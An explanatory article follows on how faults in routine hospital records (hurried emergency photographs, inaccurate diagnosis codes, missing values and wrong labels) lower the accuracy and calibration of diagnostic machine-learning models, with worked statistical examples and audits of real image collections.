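# How poor data quality in routine clinical records degrades diagnostic machine-learning models

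## How a diagnostic model is built from hospital records

A diagnostic machine-learning model is a computer program that takes information about a patient, such as a photograph, an X-ray or a list of laboratory values, and estimates the probability that the patient has a particular disease. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the program's rules by adjusting them until its estimates closely match the known diagnoses of past cases. Most developers take these cases from hospital archives, because collecting thousands of new ones under controlled conditions is slow and expensive. Researchers call records made during ordinary care and later gathered for research retrospective data. Staff made these records mostly to treat patients, but also to support insurance claims or document injuries for a court. A model trained on them can reproduce their faults, and its accuracy may fall at a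 hospital with different cameras, staff or patients.

*A Practical Approach to Assessing the Completeness of Electronic Health Records* (2026) defines data quality as the degree to which data meet the requirements of their intended use. By that definition, a photograph can be good enough for a surgeon who needs to see a wound but poor as training data. In *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024) reviewed 120 studies and found 461 different terms for aspects of data quality, which they reduced to 15 dimensions for medical training data. Following one case from the bedside to the finished model shows where most of these dimensions matter.

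### The photograph and the archive

In a hypothetical case, a 68-year-old woman comes to an emergency department at 2 a.m. with a red, hot, swollen shin. The doctor suspects cellulitis, a bacterial infection of the deeper skin, and asks for a photograph, which a nurse takes on a phone.

When a nurse photographs red skin on a patient's leg, the light may be dim, the flash may bleach the redness, or the patient may move. The nurse may also stand so close that the photograph shows no knee or ankle to indicate where the red patch is. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *A Smartphone App for Improving Clinical Photography in Emergency Departments*, timed 48 nurses at a busy Taiwanese emergency department and found that more than half took two photographs, often because the first did not clearly show which body part it was. The nurses had training in clinical photography, and an observer stood beside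 them. In burn care, DeVault, Bruce and colleagues (2026), in *935. Flash Forward*, list poor lighting, distracting backgrounds and wrong angles as faults that can misrepresent an injury.

Planned photography is more controlled. For *Variability in Nurses' Assessments and Concordance of Multimodal Generative AI Models* (2026), researchers in Spain photographed 30 wounds during scheduled dressing changes, always with the same phone, from about 50 centimetres, at a right angle and against a green drape. They took three pictures of each wound and chose the best by vote.

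The emergency photograph must then reach the woman's file. *Patients' Experiences and Attitudes of Using a Secure Mobile Phone App* points out that it may never get there if the nurse takes it with the phone's ordinary camera app and texts it to the doctor. In the Taiwanese department, nurses using digital cameras had to walk to a computer, connect the camera, pick out the right pictures and upload them. This took about 72 of the 96 seconds the whole job required, and colleagues often interrupted them on the way. On 6 of 48 occasions the camera still held an earlier patient's pictures, some of which may never have reached a file. The hospital's reporting system listed 9 to 13 missing or misfiled photographs a year, counting only the errors somebody noticed. An app that scanned the patient's wristband and uploaded the pictures directly cut the total time to about 25 seconds.

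Archiving also removes some images and data. At the burn unit in *757 Focusing the Lens on Burn Wound Photography*, a medical photographer deletes blurred pictures before they enter the record. This is sensible for patient care, but it leaves developers with cleaner images than bedside phones produce. To comply with privacy rules, researchers also strip the EXIF data, which records the camera model, time and exposure settings, as in *Multimodal large language model versus emergency physicians for burn assessment*. Without it, nobody can check afterwards whether one group of patients was photographed mostly with one phone.

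### Retrieval and labelling

Six years later, a research group wants to build a model that can tell cellulitis from conditions that resemble it. A model that sorts patients into those with and without a disease is called a classifier. The group searches the hospital database for photographs by diagnosis code. These codes usually come from the ICD-10, the World Health Organization's catalogue of diseases.

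In the invented case, the night doctor entered the code for cellulitis. Three days later, a dermatologist on the ward concluded that the woman's skin was inflamed because of failing leg veins, not infection. A search by emergency code returns her as a case of cellulitis. A search by final diagnosis returns her correctly, but only because the hospital admitted her. If she had gone home that night, her record would contain no later diagnosis. Real diagnoses can also change substantially between admission and discharge. *The discrepancy between admission and discharge diagnoses* describes an emergency diagnosis of meningitis that became viral fever, and one of "diabetic foot" that became critical limb ischaemia, a severe lack of blood supply to the leg.

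The diagnostic codes vary in quality. *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes* (Tran, Tham and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Tasmania's four public emergency departments, any clinician may enter the code for any patient, even one they never treated, and the system does not log who entered it. Two reviewers checked 300 visits. They agreed on the rating of 208 codes and judged 139 of those (66.8%) correct. Only 9 were clearly wrong, but 33 were true and too general. The researchers left out the 92 visits on which the reviewers disagreed, which were probably harder to code. Vague codes matter because a search for cellulitis will miss a patient whose code is "swollen leg".

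*Limitations of pulmonary embolism ICD-10 codes in emergency department administrative data* (Burles, Innes and colleagues, 2017) shows how searching records by diagnosis code can misidentify patients with pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. At four hospitals in Calgary, trained coders translated the doctors' written diagnoses into codes. Of 1,453 patients with the embolism code, 257 did not have an embolism. In 193 of those cases, the doctor had written something like "query PE" or "rule out PE", and the coder had recorded a suspicion as a diagnosis. Another 117 patients did have an embolism but were given a different code or none. Anyone who trained a model on the coded cases without checking the charts would have used a set in which about one in six positive cases was false.

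The research group now needs a reference standard, the diagnosis it will take as correct, which developers call the label in training data. It can accept the codes, read the full charts, or ask experts to look at the photographs again. Experts disagree with one another, even though rereading seems the most careful of these options. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites an exercise in which seven radiologists judged 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia. All seven agreed on 52 images, and they split four to three on 11. The organisers had picked half of the images because a model had called them positive, so radiologists might well agree more often on an ordinary day's X-rays.

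If the dermatologists who reread the photographs to supply the labels see nothing else, the labels record only their visual impressions, with no information from blood tests or the later course of the illness. A model that matches those labels has matched only those impressions. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (2026), a review of dental AI, notes that the main reporting guidelines require a description of the people who made the labels, but that none requires a label obtained independently of the image under test.

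### Splitting and training

The group divides its patients at random into a training set and a test set. All of a patient's images must go into the same set. If the woman's two photographs are split between the sets, the model earns part of its test score by recognising a leg it has already processed. An accidental duplicate in the archive has the same effect. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) therefore say in the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, the reporting guideline for medical prediction models, that no participant should appear in both sets.

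Even a clean random split into training and test data is weaker evidence of a model's accuracy than many papers imply. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object to calling the two parts independent, since both come from the same source. If the hospital's coders routinely recorded "query cellulitis" as cellulitis, the error will be in both parts, and the model will be scored as correct for repeating it. Researchers can also repeat a random split until they get a result they like.

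For training, software shrinks each photograph to a fixed size and feeds it to a neural network, a long series of adjustable calculations that outputs a probability of cellulitis, *p*, between 0 and 1. The algorithm then computes a penalty from *p* and the label, commonly −ln(*p*) when the label is "cellulitis" and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is not. If the network gives the woman's leg a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 0.11 with the correct label, no cellulitis, but 2.30, about twenty times as large, with the night doctor's code. With that code, the algorithm adjusts the network to score legs like hers higher. It does not check whether the label is true or whether the feature that lowers the penalty has anything to do with skin. That feature may be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease.

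### The dimensions of data quality

Five dimensions cover the faults in this story, and emergency work makes each of them harder to get right.

Signal is the fidelity of the recording, meaning its sharpness, exposure, freedom from motion, and the position of the body in the frame. Frightened or confused patients move, and Tan and Mills (2024), in *Designing Chinese hospital emergency departments to leverage artificial intelligence*, list uncontrolled movement as a cause of degraded CT scans. Other patients cannot sit up, and on a portable chest X-ray taken lying flat, the heart looks larger and fluid around the lung spreads into a faint layer instead of collecting visibly at the bottom. Cleaner training data is not always better, however. Schwabe and colleagues argue that the noise in training should resemble the noise in use, because a network trained only on crisp images has not learned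 to handle noisy ones.

Data are consistent when the same finding is recorded in the same way, whoever records it and with whatever device. This applies to cameras, file formats, units and definitions. Consistency is hard to maintain in an emergency department, where many operators work around the clock. According to the burn unit's report, photography has become faster and easier since phones arrived, but less consistent. Clinicians also apply definitions differently. In a study that Van Calster and colleagues describe, 40 clinicians examined 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, and the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% depending on the clinician. Some had asked more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

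Completeness is the extent to which values are present. Tan and Mills note that staff sometimes omit vital signs that they must collect by hand. These gaps are rarely random. A missing blood pressure may mean that the team was busy resuscitating the patient, or that the patient looked well enough that no one measured it.

A model trained on photographs from six years ago reflects the phones, patients and medical definitions of that time. The stage of illness at which a photograph is taken also matters. Emergency staff see disease early, before its typical signs have developed, and they often get a single chance to record it. Once someone has cleaned the wound, painted it with coloured antiseptic or started antibiotics, a later photograph cannot show its original appearance.

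Whether a label is correct depends on what happens after the diagnosis is first recorded. Emergency doctors must write down a diagnosis before all the test results are back, and Burles and colleagues describe one way a guess becomes permanent. A doctor writes "?PE" (suspected pulmonary embolism) and goes off shift, the result arrives, and the colleague who takes over never amends the chart.

### Measuring accuracy

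Suppose the finished classifier runs on 1,000 new patients with skin complaints, 100 of whom have cellulitis. It flags every patient whose estimated probability of cellulitis exceeds a chosen threshold and classifies the rest as not having it.

| | Cellulitis | No cellulitis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Cleared | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model does not flag, here 720 of 900, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 90 of 270, or one in three. It depends on how common the disease is. At a hospital where 20 in 1,000 patients have cellulitis, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would correctly flag 18 patients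 and wrongly flag 196, so its positive predictive value would drop to about 8%.

A lower threshold would raise sensitivity and reduce specificity, so each pair of sensitivity and specificity values describes the model at one threshold. The AUC, or area under the curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. In 64,800 of them the model flagged the sick patient and cleared the healthy one, so it must have scored the sick patient higher. In 1,800 it did the reverse, so it must have scored the healthy patient higher. The order of the remaining 23,400 depends on scores that the table does not show, so the AUC could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.98.

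Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 30% probability, about 30 in 100 have the disease. AUC does not measure calibration. If someone halved every probability the model produced, the ranking of patients and therefore the AUC would stay the same, but a doctor who treats patients at 30% or above would now leave many sick patients untreated. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) stresses that the measures from the table (sensitivity, specificity and predictive values) do not measure calibration either.

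Errors in the reference standard affect all of these figures. If the woman with inflamed veins is wrongly labelled as having cellulitis in the test set and the model correctly rules it out, she is counted among the ten missed cases in the lower left cell.

### Internal, temporal and external validation

Testing a model is called validation, and the faults it can reveal depend on where the test patients come from. Internal validation uses held-out data from the same source as the training data, as in the random split above. It can reveal overfitting, in which a model has fitted accidental details of its training cases and does worse on new ones, but it cannot reveal a fault common to the whole archive.

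External validation tests the unchanged model on data from another hospital or from a later period at the same one. The second kind is called temporal validation. For the cellulitis classifier, a temporal test brings in newer phones, new staff and perhaps a revised coding system. A test at another hospital adds different lighting, photographers and patient mix. Such differences between a model's training data and the data it processes in use are called dataset shift.

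Temporal testing works best on patients who arrive after developers have finished building the model. Collins, Dhiman and their co-authors consider splitting existing records by date unsatisfactory because a model trained on the older records reflects past care, while one trained on the newer records can be tested only on earlier patients.

A good result at one outside site does not show that a model will work at others. Van Calster and colleagues regard a single external validation as evidence about one place and time, and recommend testing across many sites, with a local check before any hospital adopts the model. This check can be a silent trial, in which the model runs on live patients while clinicians do not see its output. In machine-learning papers, "validation data" often means the cases that developers used to tune the model, so a good score on them is not a test result.

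## How noise, missing data and wrong labels lower accuracy: the statistics

Some of the damage that poor records do to a classifier can be calculated without testing a real model. Suppose the cellulitis network gives each photograph a score, which its last step converts into a probability. In patients without cellulitis, the scores follow a normal distribution (a symmetrical bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. In patients with cellulitis, the scores are also normally distributed with a variance of 1, but their mean is 2. These numbers are hypothetical and chosen for easy calculation.

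If the scores of sick and healthy patients each follow a bell curve, the AUC is Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)). Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean scores of sick and healthy patients, σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. With means of 2 and 0 and variances of 1, the AUC is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92. A threshold of 1 is one unit from each mean, so the model flags Φ(1) = 84% of the sick patients and clears 84% of the healthy ones.

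### Random noise

Now suppose that hurried photography adds a random error to each score, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The means of the two curves don't change, but the variances add, so both curves now have a variance of 2. The AUC falls to Φ(2/√4) = 0.84. At the threshold of 1, sensitivity and specificity both fall to Φ(1/√2), or 76%.

In a group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cellulitis, the model without noise flags 84 of the patients with cellulitis and 143 of those without it, for a positive predictive value of 37%. Noise lowers sensitivity and specificity by eight percentage points each, so the model flags 76 patients with cellulitis and 216 without it, and the positive predictive value falls to 26%. Changing the threshold does not fix this, because it only trades missed cases against false alarms.

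If a nurse takes two photographs and the software averages their scores, the variance of independent noise halves and the AUC recovers to 0.88. But both photographs come from the same phone in the same dim room, so they will usually share some error, which averaging does not remove.

### A uniform shift

Suppose instead that a hospital's phones underexpose every picture, and that this lowers every score by 0.5. The patients' ranking does not change, so the AUC stays at 0.92. But at the old threshold of 1, sensitivity falls from 84% to 69% and specificity rises from 84% to 93%. The model now misses 31 of every 100 patients with cellulitis instead of 16. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would miss the problem. One that monitored only positive predictive value would record an improvement, from 37% to 53%, because false alarms fell by a larger proportion than correct alarms.

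A shift is easy to fix once someone has found it. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 restores both rates to 84%.

Real models sometimes keep their ranking but lose their calibration. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* describes a model that predicts long hospital stays after aortic repair. At a second hospital it still ranked patients very well, but it underestimated their risk throughout, with a calibration intercept of 1.63. The intercept is the average gap between true and predicted risk on the log-odds scale, and 0 is perfect. In the cellulitis example, the shift of 0.5 produces an intercept of 1. The study attributes its gap mainly to differences in patients and discharge policies, so it does not show that measurement caused the pattern.

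### The same score, a different probability

Random noise degrades a model's probabilities as well as its rankings. In a clinic where half the patients have cellulitis, the curve for sick patients on clean records is e² = 7.4 times as high at a score of 2 as the curve for healthy ones. The odds of disease at that score are therefore 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%. Noise widens and flattens both curves, which lowers the ratio to e = 2.7 and the probability to 73%. At a score of 0, the probability of disease is 12% on clean records and 27% on noisy ones.

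A model trained on noisy records arrives at the 73% by itself. Its training algorithm finds a weaker link between score and disease, and the weight it puts on the score shrinks from 2 to 1. Statisticians call this shrinkage regression dilution. In this example the shrinkage factor is the clean variance divided by the total variance, or 1/(1 + 1). The smaller weight is the right one for noisy records, so the harm comes from moving the model to records of a different quality. The four possible pairings are:

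| Trained on | Used on | AUC | Model's probability at a score of 2 | True probability | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.92 | 88% | 88% | 1 |
| Clean | Noisy | 0.84 | 88% | 73% | 0.5 |
| Noisy | Noisy | 0.84 | 73% | 73% | 1 |
| Noisy | Clean | 0.92 | 73% | 88% | 2 |

A calibration slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the model's probabilities are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average.

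In the table, the AUC depends only on the records the model is applied to, because the example has a single score and training affects only how that score is converted into a probability. In a model with several inputs, noise in one input during training shrinks its weight relative to the others, so the model ranks patients less accurately, even on clean records.

### When hospitals measure differently

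Hospitals seldom divide into those with clean data and those with noisy data. Van Calster and colleagues list reasons why two hospitals may record different values for similar patients, such as laboratory kits from different makers, different methods of measuring blood pressure, and judgements that depend on the clinician's experience. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, the reporting guidance for studies that pool several hospitals or regions, adds that the size of measurement error may vary between sites.

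Two papers from 2019 worked out the consequences. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, studied logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. They describe a rough measurement *W* of a quantity *X* as

*W* = ψ + θ*X* + ε.

For example, a scale that always reads two kilos too high has a ψ of 2. If patients report their own weight and heavier people understate it more, θ is below 1. The term ε is the random variation from one reading to the next. When ψ, θ or the size of ε differs between sick and healthy patients, the error is differential. This can happen if staff weigh the patients they suspect of disease and ask the rest for their weight.

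Luijken and her co-authors examined 432 combinations of measurement error. For each, they built a model on 2,000 simulated patients and tested it on 2,000 others, repeating this 10,000 times. When random error was the same in the development and test groups, the AUC of the one-predictor model stayed at 0.70 and the calibration slope at 1. When the only difference was larger random error in the test group, the average AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.66 and the median slope fell to 0.38. When the test group's random error was smaller, the AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.75, but the slope rose to 3.1. A constant offset did not change the AUC but made the model overestimate risk for all patients.

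The rise in AUC can mislead developers. A model that does better on a carefully measured research dataset than on its own training records looks like a success, even though its probabilities are now far too close to the average risk. For the same reason, the paper warns that measuring everything as precisely as possible during development can backfire if the hospitals that adopt the model will never measure as precisely.

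*How variation in predictor measurement affects the discriminative ability and transportability* (Pajouheshnia, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) derives a formula linking measurement error to the AUC of a logistic regression model. Its example uses D-dimer, a blood marker of clotting, in patients suspected of having a deep vein thrombosis, a clot usually in the leg. More noise in the D-dimer measurement lowered the expected AUC. A constant error did not lower it, provided the error was the same in patients with and without a clot. The paper concludes that when several kinds of error differ between two hospitals at once, the change in AUC is hard to predict, and the AUC may even rise.

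The proviso about sick and healthy patients matters because a difference in how staff record the two groups can inflate the AUC. Suppose doctors who already suspect cellulitis ask for a closer, better-lit photograph, and this raises only the sick patients' scores, by 0.5. The AUC in the archive rises from 0.92 to 0.96, but the extra 0.04 disappears at a hospital where every patient gets the same kind of photograph. A model's reliance on such a difference is called a shortcut.

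Most later work on this question has come from the same circle of researchers, who extended the result and applied it to real data. In *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models*, Luijken, Wynants and colleagues (2020) used patient records on ovarian tumours, hereditary bowel cancer and early pregnancy. They swapped one measurement for a plausible alternative, such as a tumour's average diameter for its largest diameter, and built and tested each model on the same patients so that only the measurement changed. Across nine swaps, the AUC changed by between −0.08 and +0.08, while the calibration slope ranged from 0.50 to 1.67.

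Most models hardly changed when the alternative measurement was used for both building and testing. The ovarian model had an AUC of 0.94 with either diameter. The exception was a model that used a pregnancy hormone. Measuring the hormone in urine instead of blood serum lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.81, but the dataset included only 75 women and the confidence intervals overlap. For the models in this study, calibration was much more fragile than discrimination.

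Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, turned the theory into a check that developers can run before a model goes into use. Developers look up how much the clinic's measurements are likely to differ from the study's, simulate that difference, and report the expected loss in predictive performance. In the paper's simulations, which concerned the future risk of an event, the AUC fell from 0.74 to as low as 0.58.

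A model can also do worse elsewhere because the disease is more or less common there. If the share of patients with cellulitis drops from 50% to 10%, the probability of cellulitis at a score of 2 on clean records falls from 88% to 45%, even with the same cameras. The AUC stays at 0.92 because the score distributions of patients with and without cellulitis have not changed. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix (2024)* explains that in diagnosis the disease causes the findings, so a change in how common it is upsets calibration but not discrimination (the ranking that AUC measures). The opposite should hold for models that predict future events, and the paper's review of 1,382 models found that discrimination did vary more in those.

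A drop in a diagnostic model's AUC is a rough clue that something other than prevalence has changed. Possible causes include noise in the records and milder illness among the sick patients, which would make their scores overlap more with those of patients without the disease, even if the records had no faults.

### Missing values

A missing value can lower accuracy more than a noisy one. Suppose the photograph is missing for half the patients, for reasons unrelated to their health, and the software gives each of them a score of 1, the midpoint between the groups. The model correctly ranks 92% of the pairs in which both patients have a photograph and 84% of those in which only one does. In the remaining quarter of pairs, neither patient has a photograph, and the model does no better than chance. The overall AUC is 0.78, lower than with the random noise.

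How much a gap distorts a model depends on why it exists. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) uses the three standard categories. Data are missing completely at random when the gap has no connection with the patient, as when a memory card fails. They are missing at random when the gap depends only on information in the record, which, despite the name, does not mean by chance. For example, if nurses skip blood pressure more often in young patients and the record contains everyone's age, an analyst can allow for it. Data are missing not at random when the gap depends on something unrecorded, often the missing value itself. This is the case when no one takes a patient's blood pressure because the patient looked well, unless someone wrote down how the patient looked. An analyst cannot tell the second and third categories apart from the data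 alone, because doing so would require the unrecorded information.

The reason a value is missing can also change category between a model's development and its use. Tsvetanova et al. point out that when missingness depends on the diagnosis, developers can correct for it because they know the diagnosis. When the model is used on a patient, nobody knows the diagnosis yet.

A simulation study compared the usual remedies for missing data in 600 scenarios, each with 100,000 patients for building a model and 100,000 for testing it. One remedy is to drop patients with incomplete records. Others fill each gap with an average or with an estimate from the patient's other data. Multiple imputation repeats the estimate several times with random variation and pools the results. No remedy was best in every scenario. If doctors will have to enter every value before the model runs, multiple imputation that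 takes account of the diagnosis worked best, in both development and testing. If the model will run with gaps, developers should use the same method to fill them at every stage. When the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself, none of the remedies gave an unbiased estimate of how the model would perform on complete data.

Gaps in the data can also improve a model until the pattern of gaps changes. In the photograph example, suppose that half the clinic's patients have cellulitis, and that staff photograph 70% of them but only 30% of the other patients. A missing photograph is then evidence against cellulitis. A model that uses this evidence reaches an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.78 when the gaps were random. If staff later photograph a random half of each group, the same model's AUC falls to 0.74.

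In *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, Groenwold (2020) simulated 20,000 patients, half of whom lacked one measurement. A model that used the missingness as a predictor had an AUC of 0.70 while doctors' reasons for measuring stayed the same, compared with 0.66 for a model built on complete data. It did better because the doctors' choices reflected something about the patients that the measurement did not capture. When the data were instead missing at random, its AUC fell to 0.54, barely better than chance. Groenwold suggests that such a change could happen if doctors learn that ordering a cholesterol test raises a patient's predicted risk and then order it differently.

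His data were artificial and he tried only one set, so the size of the fall may not be typical. Other papers on the method describe similar risks. The review *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* considers a marker for missing values reasonable if the model stays in the setting where it was developed, but risky if it moves to one with different rules for ordering tests. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* notes that such a marker can make a model repeat a suspicion the doctor already had.

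Leaving out the patchy measurement can also stop a model from generalizing to other patients. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability (2026)* shows how this can happen by comparing a model that includes a selectively recorded measurement with a smaller one that omits it.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction (2026)* reports an extreme case of missing data, in which models for chronic kidney disease were applied to a hospital database that lacked seven of their inputs. With those inputs filled in, the models had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.58. Established kidney models reach 0.80 to 0.90 in studies that measured every input. The two sets of figures come from different models and different patients, so the difference between them does not measure how much filling in values lowered the AUC.

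### Wrong labels in the test

So far the labels have been correct. Errors in the reference standard change the measured accuracy even of a flawless model. Suppose a model identifies cellulitis perfectly, and a hospital scores it against diagnosis codes that have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them sick:

| | Coded as cellulitis | Coded as something else | Total |
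|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model (all sick) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Cleared by the model (all healthy) | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The model flagged 90 of the 135 cellulitis cases in the codes, so its apparent sensitivity is 67%. Its apparent specificity is still 99%, because the patients coded as healthy include only ten missed cases alongside 855 healthy people. When half of the patients are sick, the same codes make the model look 95% sensitive and 90% specific. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes the same pattern, in which the error in specificity grows and the error in sensitivity shrinks as a disease becomes more common.

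The model in the running example has a true AUC of 0.92, but its AUC measured against these codes would be about 0.78 at 10% prevalence. Of the 1,453 Calgary codes for pulmonary embolism, 257 were false, so a perfect model would appear only 82% sensitive when tested against them.

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated the effect of errors in a newer source of labels, language models that extract diagnoses from radiologists' written reports. At 10% prevalence, labels that caught every case but had 90% specificity made a perfect model look about 53% sensitive. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives that figure for 95% specificity, which would make the model look 69% sensitive. At 90% prevalence, labels with 90% sensitivity made a perfect model look about 53% specific. For rare diseases, then, false positive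 labels cause most of the error in measured accuracy.

If the sensitivity and specificity of the reference standard are known, the true number of sick patients can be calculated. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) gives the formulas. For the table above, the calculation is (135 × 0.95 + 865 × 0.95 − 865) / 0.85, which gives the correct count of 100. The divisor is the sensitivity plus the specificity of the reference standard, minus 1. In practice, these two values are hard to estimate because doing so requires a better standard to compare with.

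All of this assumes that the model's errors are independent of the errors in the labels. If they make the same mistakes, the bias reverses. A model that reproduced the codes exactly would flag the same 135 patients and score 100% on every metric, even though it would miss 10 sick patients and raise 45 false alarms. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) found that independent errors commonly make a classifier look worse than it is, while strongly shared errors make it look better.

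Foody's most extreme case was a classifier no better than a coin toss, scored against labels that were 30% wrong. If half the patients are sick and every wrong label belongs to a patient the classifier also gets wrong, the classifier appears to have 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The labels and the classifier are likely to be wrong about the same patients whenever the labels come from the same image that the model analyses, or from the same hospital's coding habits.

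### Wrong labels in training

Wrong labels in the training set cause a different kind of harm. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems (2024)*, a review, distinguishes three kinds of label error. The chance of an error may be the same for every patient, depend only on the true diagnosis, or depend on the patient's features as well.

The first two do fairly little harm when data are plentiful. Suppose the codes have the same 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity whatever the leg looks like. If a share *p* of the patients at some score are sick, a share 0.05 + 0.85*p* will have the code for cellulitis. At a score of 2 in the half-sick clinic, 88% are sick and 80% have the code, so a model trained on the codes predicts 80%. Its probabilities are wrong, but the share with the code always rises with *p*, so the ranking of patients stays the same and the true AUC is still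 0.92.

Wrong labels also distort calibration tests. If 88% of a group of patients have a disease but only 80% are coded as having it, a model that correctly predicts 88% will look overconfident, while one that learned 80% from the codes will look perfectly calibrated. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels (2026)* proposes a correction for this confusion between the model's errors and the labellers' errors when several fallible people have labelled each example.

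The third kind of error is the most dangerous. Patients wrongly labelled as having cellulitis tend to resemble real cases, as the woman with failing leg veins did. Once the algorithm has learned to give patients like her higher scores, some of them may rank above patients with mild but genuine infections. More records from the same hospital do not help, since they contain the same mistake. According to the review, researchers who add artificial label errors to test a method rarely simulate this kind, although it is the most realistic. Much of the evidence that methods tolerate wrong labels therefore comes from the easier kinds.

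### What the theory assumes about the model

The example relies on bell curves of equal width and on noise unrelated to the disease. The 2019 simulations by Luijken and colleagues cover only logistic regression, with one or two continuous inputs and roughly equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. In logistic regression, an error of one unit in an input always changes the weighted sum by that input's weight, so anyone who knows the weight and the size of the error can calculate the noise in the score.

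A deep network has no such weight. Blurring a photograph changes many pixel values, and the effect on the score depends on the picture and on which features the network uses. The same blur may leave one patient's score unchanged and move another's across the threshold. It may widen the two curves, lower them, or do both, and two networks with equal AUCs on sharp pictures can respond differently. The variance of 1 in the example was an assumption, and no formula gives the variance that a shaky hand causes. Researchers have to measure it by degrading images on purpose or collecting bad ones.

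*Prediction in Measurement Error Models (2024)* starts from the observation that prediction from an error-prone input remains a problem even when the error model is completely known. This is true even for simple models. In the example, a score of 2 on noisy records means a 73% probability only because the example also specifies how the clean scores are distributed among the patients. In a clinic with a different mix of patients, the same noise and the same score would give a different probability.

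The reassuring result about random label errors holds only when data are plentiful. A network with millions of adjustable parameters can memorise individual wrong labels when its training set is small, and it then ranks new patients less accurately even if the errors are purely random.

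## How often routine records are poor: audits and surveys

The calculations so far used invented noise levels and error rates. Finding the real ones requires grading a sample of records. Published rates of poor records range from a few in ten thousand to nearly all. Most of that spread comes from how strictly the graders defined "poor" and whether they saw every recording or only those that staff chose to keep.

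### Eye photographs in an emergency department

In *Diagnostic utility of an automated fundus-OCT camera in the emergency department*, Guttha, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed a year of images from a Manhattan hospital. The camera photographs the back of the eye (the fundus) and takes optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. It aligns and focuses itself, and eye doctors in training operated it.

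One author graded the images from 288 patients as 1 (no useful diagnostic features), 2 (identifiable structures and lesions) or 3 (clear detail). About 92% of the photographs and 94% of the OCT scans were graded 2 or 3. The paper's discussion describes all of these as good, although a 2 is only adequate on its own scale.

Patients who could see no better than 20/200 (roughly the top letter of an eye chart) had eight times the odds of a poor picture (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 20), and those over 65 had nearly five times the odds. The authors suspect the cause was cloudiness inside the eye or trouble holding a steady gaze. Patients who came in the first three months of the training year, when the operators were newest, had about the same odds as the rest, but the confidence interval (0.37 to 3.49) is too wide to rule out a sizeable effect.

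This clustering is more troubling for model developers than the 8% average. Patients with the worst sight presumably include many of those with the most serious eye disease, so discarding poor pictures also excludes some of the patients who most need a diagnosis.

The 92% is also a flattering figure. Doctors chose whom to photograph, except when they suspected a blocked retinal artery. They had usually examined the patient first, so they could skip an eye that would not photograph well. They imaged 316 patients in a year with at least 646 eye consultations. If a first attempt failed, they often took another, and the grader scored only the best picture of each type. The researchers also excluded 28 patients, 9% of those imaged, because they could not match the pictures to a chart or a consultation order. About as many patients had a poor photograph. The researchers acknowledge the selection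 and say their rate may not hold elsewhere.

### Chest X-rays in the archive

MIMIC-CXR is a public collection of 377,100 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital that many research groups use to train models. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation*, manually checked 75,216 of the images for any that a radiologist could not properly interpret and would want retaken. They found 22, or about one in 3,400, that were severely cropped or distorted, or did not show the chest structures at all.

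To search the whole collection, they trained a network on normal images and 500 artificially spoiled ones, and two people checked every image it flagged. This search found 83 unreadable images. If the fifth of the collection checked by hand was typical, there should be about 110, so the network probably missed some. In a test, it had caught 17 of 20.

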